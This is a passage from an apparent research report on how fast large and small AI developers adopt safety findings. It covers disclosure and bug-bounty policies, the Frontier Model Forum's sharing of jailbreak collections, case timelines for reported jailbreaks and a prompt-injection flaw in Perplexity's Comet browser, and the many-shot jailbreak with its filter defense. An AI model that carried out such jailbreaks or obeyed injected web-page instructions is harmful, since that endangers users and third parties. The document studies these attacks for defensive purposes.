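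Their published figures allow a rough check of this explanation. Large firms tended to have more of the equipment and technical staff needed to do business online (a correlation of 0.36), and firms with more of these adopted more (an effect of 0.47). Multiplying the two gives an advantage of about 0.17. Large firms also had better-connected computer systems, which adds about 0.05, for a total of about 0.22. The direct disadvantage of size, which comes from something other than these resources, was 0.12. It offsets more than half of the total and leaves 0.10, close to the overall advantage of 0.12 that the survey found.

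The simple correlation is more useful for choosing between a large and a small supplier, because the large supplier's resources come with it. A funder who wants to know what a startup could do with better tools and more specialists would learn more from the other figure, which suggests that well-equipped small firms might overtake large ones.

The survey suggests that size helps organizations less in using innovations than in adopting them, but not that it helps at first and then hinders. The advantage of large firms shrank from 0.12 to 0.05 between the two stages without becoming a disadvantage. In the richer countries, size had a negative effect of similar strength at all three stages. Damanpour's *Organizational Complexity and Innovation* had also considered the stage of adoption, but it is not among the circumstances that changed the effect of size in his final model. A weakness of the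 survey is that it questioned each firm only once, so it compares firms at different stages and does not follow any firm from first interest to routine use.

Vincent and colleagues found that size still had a positive effect, of 0.15, on product innovation, meaning the launch of new products, when their statistical model held resources, age and several other characteristics constant. One possible explanation is that a firm can launch a new product alongside its old ones, whereas doing business online meant rebuilding how the firm bought, sold and kept its records. Inertia should hinder the second kind of change more. If so, a large AI lab might add a new filter to its service fairly easily but have much more trouble adopting a dangerous-capability evaluation that can delay a launch, because the evaluation changes who decides whether a launch goes ahead.

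In the survey, firms under more competitive pressure were more likely to take an interest in the internet and to adopt it, but slightly less likely to make its use routine. Zhu and colleagues suspect that competition pushes firms to the next technology before they have learned to use the last one. Leading AI developers compete fiercely and replace their models every few months, so they too could adopt safeguards without making them routine.

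### How far these results apply to AI safety

Much of this research measures how many innovations an organization has adopted. Of the 134 samples that Vincent and colleagues analyzed, 71 used a count of innovations and another 30 recorded only whether the organization had adopted one. A hospital with forty departments will have adopted more new equipment than a village clinic, even if it always takes longer to adopt it. The studies of cash machines are better evidence about speed, but they cover one machine in one industry.

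A more serious difference is who benefits. Vagnani and Volpe combined 165 studies of why managers adopt innovations. The attributes most closely tied to managers' decisions included relative advantage (how much better off the innovation leaves the adopter than the alternatives would), complexity, and fit with what the organization already did. A bank that installs cash machines hopes to profit from them. When an AI developer blocks a request for help with a nerve agent, it bears the cost, but most of the people it protects have never paid it anything.

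Spare money and specialists help an organization adopt safety findings only if it wants to use them for that. The advantage of size that these studies found could therefore be smaller for safety findings, or absent. It could also be larger, because a big developer attracts more attention from regulators, journalists and lawyers, and some laws, such as California's SB 53, single out large developers. The incentive to adopt also varies by finding. For example, a defense that stops an AI assistant from leaking a client's files protects a paying customer, and a company could advertise it.

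Guards on factory machines and patches for insecure software would make a closer comparison than cash machines, because injured workers and customers with stolen data bear much of the harm when a firm does without them. The comparison is still imperfect, since an inspector may hold a factory owner accountable for removing guards, while few laws so far require an AI developer to install a particular defense.

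If size matters as little among AI developers as it does on average in other industries, there are also too few developers to detect the effect reliably. A researcher would need about 300 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16, but only a few dozen companies train models that matter to this question. With a sample of twenty, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

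Among signatories of the Seoul commitments, the correlation between size and frontier safety policies is 0.58, or 0.49 if Anthropic counts as small. Both figures are more than twice the average from other industries. Size may matter more for AI developers, but nationality and the choice of whether to sign probably account for some of the correlation.

### What to look for among AI developers

If large organizations adopt findings faster because of their absorptive capacity, the number of people who work on safety should predict adoption better than total staff, revenue or chips. The most informative test would compare developers of similar size whose safety teams differ greatly in size. A developer should also be quickest to adopt findings that resemble its own research.

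If large developers adopt safety findings faster mainly because they have more money, their lead over small developers should grow with the cost of acting on a finding. Rewording a model's standing instructions costs almost nothing, while a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help needs biologists, a laboratory and months of work. If startups acted promptly on the cheap findings and late on the expensive ones, that would fit this explanation. If they were equally late with both, it is more likely that nobody there had read the research.

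If inertia slows large labs, they might use a defense early in one product but be slow to extend it to the rest. They should also find it harder to adopt findings that change how they approve a release than findings they can add to a running service. A large lab that protected all its products within weeks of first trying a defense would be evidence against this.

Whichever explanation is right, any lead that the large labs have should survive a count by opportunity as well as by months.

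Finally, if private benefit drives adoption, developers of every size should adopt findings that protect their own customers sooner than findings that protect strangers. Large labs might then lead in defenses against data theft but not in safeguards against biological weapons, even though they can afford both.

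## Where safety research is done and how it reaches other companies

A company that employs safety researchers can use their findings before publication. How much this helps large labs depends on how much safety research they do and how easily their results reach other companies.

### Who does the research

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80. Thirty-one were about improving the human feedback that developers use to train models, and 19 were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Ten were about robustness, meaning good behavior on unusual or hostile inputs, and nine were about safety evaluations. None were about controlling a model that might be working against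 its developer, although researchers outside the three companies had begun to study this.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a broader definition that includes reliability and bias. They compared five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and counted 795 papers from the universities and 383 from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Citations are only a rough guide to usefulness, since people read a famous company's paper partly because of who wrote it.

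Both counts are out of date, and neither includes startups, Chinese developers or nonprofits, so a defense published by Mistral or Alibaba would not appear in either. The counts show that a few large labs do a lot of influential safety research, but they don't show that small companies do little.

Where a finding comes from affects who can use it first. A university paper reaches Google and a ten-person startup on the same day, but a company's paper may describe something its own engineers have been using for months.

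### The head start

A lab that invents a defense skips most of the work that slows down everyone else. Its staff don't have to find the paper, and its researchers have probably already tested the method on the company's own model. They may also have had better data. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies can see their users' conversations and their internal reports of safety incidents, so an outsider has to guess which attacks people actually use.

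Suppose a lab's researchers finish a new filter in January, its engineers install it in March, and the paper comes out in July. A startup reads the paper that week and spends four months rebuilding the filter for its own product, finishing in November. The startup's adoption lag, measured from publication, is four months, but its users got the filter eight months after the lab's users did. If the lab had held the paper back for another six months, the startup's lag would still be four months, but its users would have got the filter fourteen months after the lab's. A study that measured only adoption lag would therefore understate small companies' disadvantage.

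A lab has this head start only on the topics it works on. Delaney and colleagues considered how each kind of safety research benefits a company, whether through a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or a more useful product. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much more helpful. They expected companies to have little reason to do more work on three neglected topics: risks from several AI systems interacting, small demonstrations of deceptive behavior, and designs that are safe from the start. If they were right, large labs will depend on other people's papers for these topics, as startups do.

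### How findings travel

Papers are the cheapest way for safety research to reach other companies because anyone can read them, but using them takes absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and apply outside research, which small companies often lack. Industry guidance is also free. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by several large developers, lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026 on its *Publications* page, covering subjects such as agent security and tests for dangerous biological knowledge. A brief on how others run an evaluation could save a small team weeks of reading, but the team would still need someone to run the evaluation.

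Findings also spread when researchers change jobs or talk informally. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers that company and university researchers wrote together, but they note that experts constantly move between the two. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in a research training program, quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Researchers who change jobs also bring knowledge that rarely gets into papers, such as which versions of a filter failed before one worked. This way of spreading findings probably favors companies that can match a large lab's salaries and those close enough to San Francisco to hear about findings in informal conversations. It can also work very well for a startup whose founders come from a large lab, as Anthropic's came from OpenAI.

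Free software spreads testing methods. Inspect, which the UK's AI Safety Institute released in May 2024, lets a developer run evaluations without writing all the code itself. The software helps least when the test questions are dangerous, because their writers can't freely post them online.

Developers have also tested each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025 and published the results. Everyone could learn from the methods, but only those two companies had a rival's safety team look for faults in their models, and neither seems to have much reason to do the same for a small startup. Cooperation among the largest labs has since grown. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to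 collaborate on AI safety*).

### The Frontier Model Forum

The most organized private channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information with one another, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page explains:

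- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and to develop datasets for testing how models handle prompts that could serve either research or an attack. The update says the sharing has helped members make their models safer, but it gives no dates or examples, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly a shared jailbreak led to a fix.

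A startup has no access to these collections, so it learns about a jailbreak when somebody publishes it, and by then attackers can read about it too.

The Frontier Model Forum still had six members on June 4, 2026, when its executive director testified before a US House committee. All six were parties to the sharing agreement, according to Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*. The Forum's home page names only the four founders, but that text is probably out of date, since the page also features a report from April 2025.

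The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria require an applicant to show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The applicant must also publicly acknowledge the risks, publish its guidelines for dealing with them, have a review process that can delay or stop a release, and promise at least three years of financial support. The criteria don't mention headcount or exclude open-weight developers, and Meta was releasing its Llama models openly when it joined.

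Few startups could meet all of these requirements. A firm that sells a contract assistant built on Claude would fail the first one. Mistral trains its own models, but it had no published safety framework in June 2026 and would probably fail on documentation. DeepSeek might now meet the formal requirements, since it recently published a policy. But the group may be reluctant to admit a Chinese company, because its director warns Congress about foreign rivals copying American models.

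Every current member is a large lab or a comparable company, so the Forum gives large developers an advantage. But it doesn't admit companies simply for being big, and xAI, Alibaba and IBM are not members. Anthropic was much smaller than it is now when it helped found the Forum in 2023, but it had a leading model and a safety team.

The Forum said in its February update that it would try sharing information with outsiders, "starting with other frontier AI companies". That could include xAI or Mistral but would still leave out most startups.

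Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a second organization, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Small companies would learn from public standards what the leaders consider adequate. But the standards could be expensive to meet, especially if three of the richest developers write them with their own budgets in mind.

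### What companies keep to themselves

Some findings don't reach other companies at all. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse or less safe than rival models. It is unclear how much safety research counts as "strategic". Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications of all kinds between 2023 and 2024. They suggest two possible reasons, competition and the lab's shift from pure research to building Gemini.

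Accounts differ on how freely OpenAI publishes its safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but that most of their work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk (risk to humanity's survival), but that other employees might feel more pressure not to publish. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to several projects that drew attention to such risks. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects these statements along with two anonymous ones. A former policy researcher said that publishing had become harder over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution. A former member of the technical staff said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded, had mostly been free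 to publish.

French-Owen and Gao may both be right, because they described different work. French-Owen mostly saw people working on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, while Gao was discussing existential risk research. If OpenAI publishes much of its long-term research and little of its practical work, it withholds the work other companies could use soonest. Consistent with this, Strauss and colleagues found only four papers about moderation and filtering in their dataset, although developers widely use both.

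Anthropic seems more open, at least according to its own researchers. Two of them told the essay's author, about two years apart, that staff could generally publish safety research but that the company didn't publish everything. Both described weighing a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it, and one also mentioned the commercial cost and the risk of misuse.

Companies have commercial reasons to hold safety research back. A lab that sells to banks may want to be the only one whose assistant never leaks a file. A method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks makes the model more useful as well as safer, so rivals would want it. A lab might also expect strict regulation and want to be the first to comply. The essay raises the more troubling possibility that a lab could discover a defense, decide it costs too much to run, and keep quiet to avoid criticism for not using it.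 There is no public evidence that this has happened. Something similar seems to happen among makers of self-driving cars. In a 2025 study cited in the essay, Sandhaus and colleagues asked people in that industry why companies don't share crash data and found that they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge.

The essay's author thinks harmless reasons probably explain most unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes weeks. Many small improvements to a filter may protect a lot of people without containing an idea that a conference would accept. Publishing the details of a defense can help attackers, and Delaney and colleagues consider this a bigger problem for some robustness research than for interpretability. Some safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them could speed up the race that worries their inventors. A few researchers also fear that models trained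 on papers about misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave.

A startup trying to protect its users can't install a filter it has never heard of, whether the inventor withheld it for profit or was too busy to publish it. Large labs don't see one another's unpublished work either, but they can afford to reinvent it.

### Does antitrust law get in the way?

Antitrust law could limit how much companies share with competitors, because it restricts agreements between them that reduce competition. Telling a rival about a new jailbreak doesn't obviously reduce competition, but agreeing with the rival to delay a product might.

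The legal uncertainty predates this autumn's dispute. In June 2026, Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks.

The debate then moved from sharing information to slowing down. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together for the sake of safety. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs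 claim that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", a term for building protection against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

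Several lawyers think the companies could cooperate without an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that a state government could authorize the cooperation. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether safety cooperation between competitors fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from regulators.

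So far, antitrust law looks like a weak explanation for slow adoption. The lawsuit challenges an alleged agreement to slow down, while the Forum's members have been exchanging jailbreaks since 2025 under rules they designed to comply with antitrust law. Uncertainty may still make lawyers cautious, and it probably affects small companies most, since they can't keep an antitrust specialist on staff. Published guidance would help small companies too, but an exemption that the largest labs negotiated for themselves might not.

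### Could AI agents stand in for a safety team?

If AI systems can do safety research, a small company might not need many researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents succeeded, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

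All ten failures were measurable, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again, which is the kind of work agents do best. Much of a safety team's work has no score, such as deciding which of this month's papers deserves an engineer's time. AI models are still poor at similar judgments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, newer models scored close to chance.

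Quite a few organizations could probably afford to repeat the Anthropic experiment on a smaller scale. The models the agents repaired are free to download, and small models are cheap to train, so the main expense would be running the agents. A startup or a university group could rent agents from one of the large labs and have them work on one failure instead of ten. It would need a reliable way to measure that failure, which published evaluations sometimes provide. It is uncertain whether rented agents would do as well as Anthropic's, and whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones.

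Small developers that train or modify their own models have the most to gain, because they can act on whatever the agents find. A firm that uses Claude through an API can't retrain it, so a better training method doesn't help the firm until Anthropic applies it. The firm could still have an agent read new papers, try published jailbreaks on its product and draft a filter.

Agents might therefore help small companies most with testing and installing other people's findings, the steps where a shortage of engineers holds them back. They could also widen the lead of the large labs in producing new findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have enough computing power to run far more agents than a startup can rent, and they can use their strongest models before anyone else. If the labs then publish less of what those agents discover, small companies will have fewer findings to adopt, despite having better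 tools for adopting them.

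## How developers handle flaws reported from outside

Someone who discovers a flaw in a model can report it directly to the company that makes it, so the company doesn't have to find the right paper among thousands. This should help small companies most, because they have the fewest people to read research. But someone at the company still has to read the report and act on it.

### Private reports and deadlines

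People who find a flaw in someone else's software can publish the details immediately, but attackers may then exploit it before a fix exists. If they tell only the company, it may do nothing and leave its users unaware of the risk. Security researchers generally favor coordinated disclosure, which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes as a private report followed by publication after a delay for repairs. According to *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), the announcement also explains how to fix the flaw or limit exposure to it.

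The delay is often 90 days, the deadline set by Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software. If the maker releases a fix in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, so that users can install the fix first. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline. For a flaw reported on March 1, the deadline is May 30. If the fix came out on April 10, Project Zero would publish on May 10. The security firm Trail of Bits uses the same periods in its *Vulnerability disclosure policy* and may allow 14 extra days when a fix is nearly ready.

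Many companies tell outsiders what to report and how in a published disclosure policy. Some also pay for valid reports through a bug bounty.

A company can also learn of a flaw by accident. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* considers an industry researcher who reviews an anonymous paper describing a severe flaw in their employer's product. Telling the employer would protect users but break the confidentiality of peer review. Large labs probably face this dilemma far more often than startups, because more of their staff review papers.

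### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

A programmer who receives a bug report can usually find the faulty lines, change them and check that the bug is gone. A flaw in an AI model is harder to fix because the model's behavior comes from all of its weights together. The developer can train the model to refuse the reported request, but different wording may still work, and the extra training may make the model refuse harmless questions too. A model can also answer the same input differently each time, so the developer may not see the behavior that was reported.

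*Many-shot jailbreaking*, which Anthropic published on April 2, 2024, described a jailbreak that used the long inputs newer models accept. It worked on Anthropic's models and on other companies' models. When Anthropic trained a model to refuse such inputs, the attack still succeeded with a longer input. Checking and altering each input before it reached the model worked better, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

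A 2% success rate may still be too high. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, an attacker would need 50 attempts on average, up from fewer than two. That would discourage someone typing by hand, but a program can send thousands of requests. "Fixed" therefore means something weaker for a jailbreak than for a software bug, and anyone who records the date of a fix should also record how much it reduced the attack's success rate.

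Anthropic had some mitigations running by the day it published the notice, so its adoption lag was zero or less, although it was not yet a very large company. It had also briefed researchers at competing companies in confidence, almost a year before the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to routinely share such information. Anthropic did not say how early it told them or how they responded, so the notice can't be used to calculate any other developer's lag.

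### What 264 AI companies accept

The broadest evidence on how AI companies receive flaw reports comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods (2025). They took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories including model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. They searched each company's website, the main bug bounty platforms and the wider web for any way to report a flaw to the company.

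Of the companies sampled, 96 (36%) had no visible channel for reporting flaws, though about a quarter of those had a web page about security. Another 8% of the sample offered only an email address or similar contact, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 40% ran a bug bounty.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Model providers did much better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and 8% having no reporting channel. By contrast, 68% of data science and machine learning platforms had no channel.

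Piao and colleagues compare the 64% of AI companies that have some channel for reporting flaws with the 72% of Fortune 100 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, that run bug bounties. But 40% of AI companies run bug bounties, so the like-for-like gap is 32 percentage points, not 8. Size may explain part of it, but Fortune 100 companies are also older than most AI companies and have had longer to set up a security department.

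A developer with a reporting channel may still reject some kinds of reports. The table shows how often the policies mentioned certain AI flaws and how often they accepted reports of them. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Type of flaw | Mentions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
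| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 |
| Copying the model (model extraction) | 10 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 |

Companies welcome reports of flaws that expose their customers' data or let a rival copy their model, but they mostly turn away reports of jailbreaks, which may endanger third parties. This is roughly the pattern to expect if companies adopt safety findings for their own benefit.

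The companies give other reasons. Google describes a jailbreak in its policy as affecting only the user's own session and warns that a complete fix may be impossible. OpenAI argues that such problems are not separate bugs that it can fix directly, and Meta mentions results that nobody can consistently reproduce. Bounties suit jailbreaks badly because they pay for each distinct bug that a company can verify and close, and a new wording may count as a new jailbreak. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Model extraction is also hard to prevent completely, because anyone who can query a model can train another on its answers, yet nine of the ten policies that mention it accept reports of it. Google says it accepts them because its models contain valuable intellectual property.

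A company that excludes jailbreaks from its main bounty program may still accept reports of them. Eight companies, including OpenAI and the smaller model maker Cohere, direct reports of AI flaws to a separate form or address and pay nothing for them. Anthropic expanded its bounty program specifically to cover jailbreaks. Of 33 bounty programs with public prices, 20 paid for AI flaws on the same scale as other bugs, nine paid more for most AI flaws, and four paid less.

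### How far the policies trailed the research

Piao and colleagues also used archived web pages to trace 205 changes to what the policies said about AI. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. They date the next change, Asana's decision to accept reports of prompt injection, to 2020, but give the month as March in one passage and June in another. The year also looks too early, because the term "prompt injection" came into use only in 2022.

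In 2021 and 2022, three companies changed how they handle flaws reported from outside. Seven did so in 2023, and five of those began accepting reports of AI flaws or broadened what they accepted. At least 20 companies made changes in 2024, and 13 of them explicitly added AI flaws to their scope. In 2025, more than 15 had made changes by August, seven of them for the first time.

These changes came well after the research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Policies also came later than the first public reports of AI incidents in 2012. The delay seems shorter for chatbots. Piao and colleagues base that finding partly on Asana's doubtful date, but companies were changing their policies to deal with chatbots in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

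Google and Microsoft may have addressed model extraction during the seven-year delay, because a company can accept a report under its general rules and fix the flaw without changing its policy. Cursor, a startup that makes a coding tool, patched a flaw that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection, even though its policy didn't mention AI. Policy dates show when companies began inviting reports, which is closer to making a pledge than to adopting a finding.

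Most of the policies also leave out problems that often reach the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving these companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content.

### What the study can and cannot show about size

Piao and colleagues sorted companies by main product and did not record how many people each employed. They suggest that the companies without a channel may be early-stage startups, which is plausible but untested.

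Among the companies named, size doesn't neatly match how welcoming their policies are to outside reports of AI flaws. Huawei, Intel and Samsung are enormous, but their policies, like Cursor's, didn't mention AI. The nine companies with the most welcoming policies include Google, Microsoft and Meta, but also Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the travel site Skyscanner. Larger companies were more likely to run a bounty themselves instead of through a platform, which reflects staffing more than willingness to listen.

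The good record of model providers is also ambiguous, because they may be larger than the average company in the sample but they also control the models the reports are about. Firms that build on someone else's model have less reason to invite reports about its behavior. Piao and colleagues recommend that such firms forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers whose model they use.

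If most of the companies without a reporting channel do turn out to be startups, the reason is more likely that nobody there has the job of reading the reports than that they lack money. Publishing an email address costs almost nothing.

The list of companies and their policies is public, so another researcher could add each company's headcount and test the effect of size directly. The 264 companies are nearly enough to detect an effect as small as the average in other industries. The test would measure how ready companies are to receive reports, which is only the first step in fixing a flaw.

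### Replies and repairs in three cases

Few records show both when an AI flaw was reported and when it was fixed. Some come from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organization that passes reports between researchers and companies.

It notified OpenAI of a ChatGPT jailbreak on December 16, 2024. Cullen wrote in a note, updated on January 30, 2025, that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. If the note included that statement by then, the mitigation took at most 45 days, half the usual deadline. The note doesn't give the date of OpenAI's first reply or mention a retest.

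The next report concerned two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots, including those of Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. CERT/CC notified five companies on March 6, 2025, then Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published the flaws on April 25. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) contains a reply from only one company, the open-weight developer DeepSeek. On March 27, three weeks after the notice, DeepSeek wrote that it regarded the problem as a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw. It promised to keep improving its protections but announced no specific repair.

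The record contains no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. That list includes both Google and the much smaller Mistral, so size doesn't separate the companies that answered from those that didn't. Some of them may still have fixed the flaw, because CERT/CC also writes that various companies had changed their services, though it doesn't name them or give dates. X had 17 days before publication while others had 50, so a direct comparison would be unfair. DeepSeek gave the fastest documented reply but has no documented fix, and later improvements to its models would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

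A startup's case has the most complete timeline. Perplexity, known for its AI search engine, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can act on web pages for the user. Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that the assistant was open to prompt injection. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, give these dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 25 | Brave reports the flaw |
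| July 27 | Perplexity replies and installs a first fix |
| July 28 | Brave finds the fix incomplete |
| August 13 | The flaw appears to be gone |
| August 20 | Brave publishes |
| After August 20 | Brave finds that similar attacks still work and reports them again |

Perplexity's head of communications maintained that the company had fixed the prompt injection flaw in its Comet browser, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Two months later, Brave found new ways to carry out these attacks, and on October 22 Perplexity's own security team called malicious prompt injection an unsolved problem. Brave had a commercial interest in finding faults in a rival's browser, but Perplexity's later admission supports Brave's account.

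Perplexity's first reply and first fix took two days, an apparently complete fix took 19 days, and a lasting fix had not arrived when Brave tested again. A study that measured only the first response would make this startup look very fast. In a study of lasting repairs, Perplexity would be a censored case, because no lasting fix had been observed by the last test. Perplexity may also look worse than OpenAI on lasting repairs because someone kept testing its product, while nobody published a similar series of retests for the ChatGPT jailbreak.

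Large labs can learn from flaws reported in a small company's product. OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, and a member of the Brave team writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had built in several of the team's security recommendations. If those recommendations came from the August post, OpenAI adopted them within about two months, without anyone having reported a flaw in its own browser.

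### Repair times in ordinary software

Records of reported flaws are much better for ordinary software than for AI. Schoen (2022) compiled Project Zero's reports from 2019 to 2021 and calculated how long each company took to release a fix.

| Maker | Flaws fixed | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 25 |
| Google | 56 | 44 |
| Mozilla | 10 | 46 |
| Adobe | 19 | 65 |
| Apple | 84 | 69 |
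| Samsung | 10 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 |

Size explains little here. Microsoft took nearly twice as long as Google to fix flaws, although both are very large, while Mozilla, which is far smaller, was almost as fast as Google. Several of the samples are small, and the averages leave out flaws that a company refused to fix or had not yet fixed, so a company with many of those looks faster than it is. Project Zero is also part of Google, though it says it treats Google's products like everyone else's.

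For three web browsers, Schoen could separate the time engineers took to write a fix from the time the company took to deliver it. In Google's Chrome, a public fix appeared after 5 days on average, and users received it 25 days later. In WebKit, the browser engine behind Apple's Safari, a fix took 12 days to appear and another 61 to reach users. In Mozilla's Firefox, the figures were 17 days and another 21, but Mozilla holds fixes back so that attackers can't study them before release. Across all 75 flaws, delivery accounted for about four-fifths of the wait. Schoen suspects that release schedules matter a lot, since Chrome updates often and Microsoft usually releases its fixes once a month.

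For closed AI models, finding a fix may take longer than installing it. A developer can install a filter quickly, but finding one that stops the attack without blocking harmless requests can take months. A large lab's slow approvals would then matter less than the skill of its safety team, at least for flaws that a filter can handle.

Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow* compares how quickly organizations with different numbers of employees close known flaws in their own systems, usually by installing fixes that someone else wrote. It found little difference between small, medium and large organizations. Large ones have more staff for the job but also more systems to patch. They also seem to prioritize more strongly, closing flaws much sooner when attackers are known to use them and leaving others open for hundreds of days. An organization patching its systems is more like a company installing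 a published defense than a lab inventing one.

Evidence is mixed on whether open-source software is patched faster. In 2010, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that open-source makers released patches faster than closed-source ones, while *Is open source security a myth* found no significant difference across 17 widely used software packages. Neither result transfers easily to open-weight models, because a volunteer can work out a repair by reading a program's source code but not by reading a file of weights.

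Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson discovered one flaw that affected most programming tools and another that affected most large language-processing systems, and reported both across the industry. *Talking Trojan* (2022) compares the responses of firms with those of nonprofits, and firms that handled reports themselves with firms that outsourced the work. The researchers had to deal with web forms, outside bounty platforms, ordinary email and encrypted mailing lists, as they recount in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022), and many open-source projects had no way to receive a confidential report. According to Piao and colleagues, the makers of language systems hardly responded, and most installed no fix at the time. Those makers included large companies, so resources alone were not enough to produce a fix.

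AI may now be making flaws easier to find than to fix. In 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its models to search other people's software for flaws. Six weeks in, people had confirmed more than 1,500 serious flaws and patched almost 100, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. If agents start finding jailbreaks at a similar rate, even a company that reads every report will need a way to decide which flaws to fix first.

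## Jailbreak defenses: what they cost and who deployed them when

A developer that fixes jailbreaks one at a time stays behind attackers, who need only one wording that it hasn't seen. Several developers have therefore added classifier safeguards, which are separate models or probes that check a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. Anthropic has published detailed figures on what its version costs to run, which allow a rough estimate of how big a company has to be before building one makes sense.

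### How Constitutional Classifiers work

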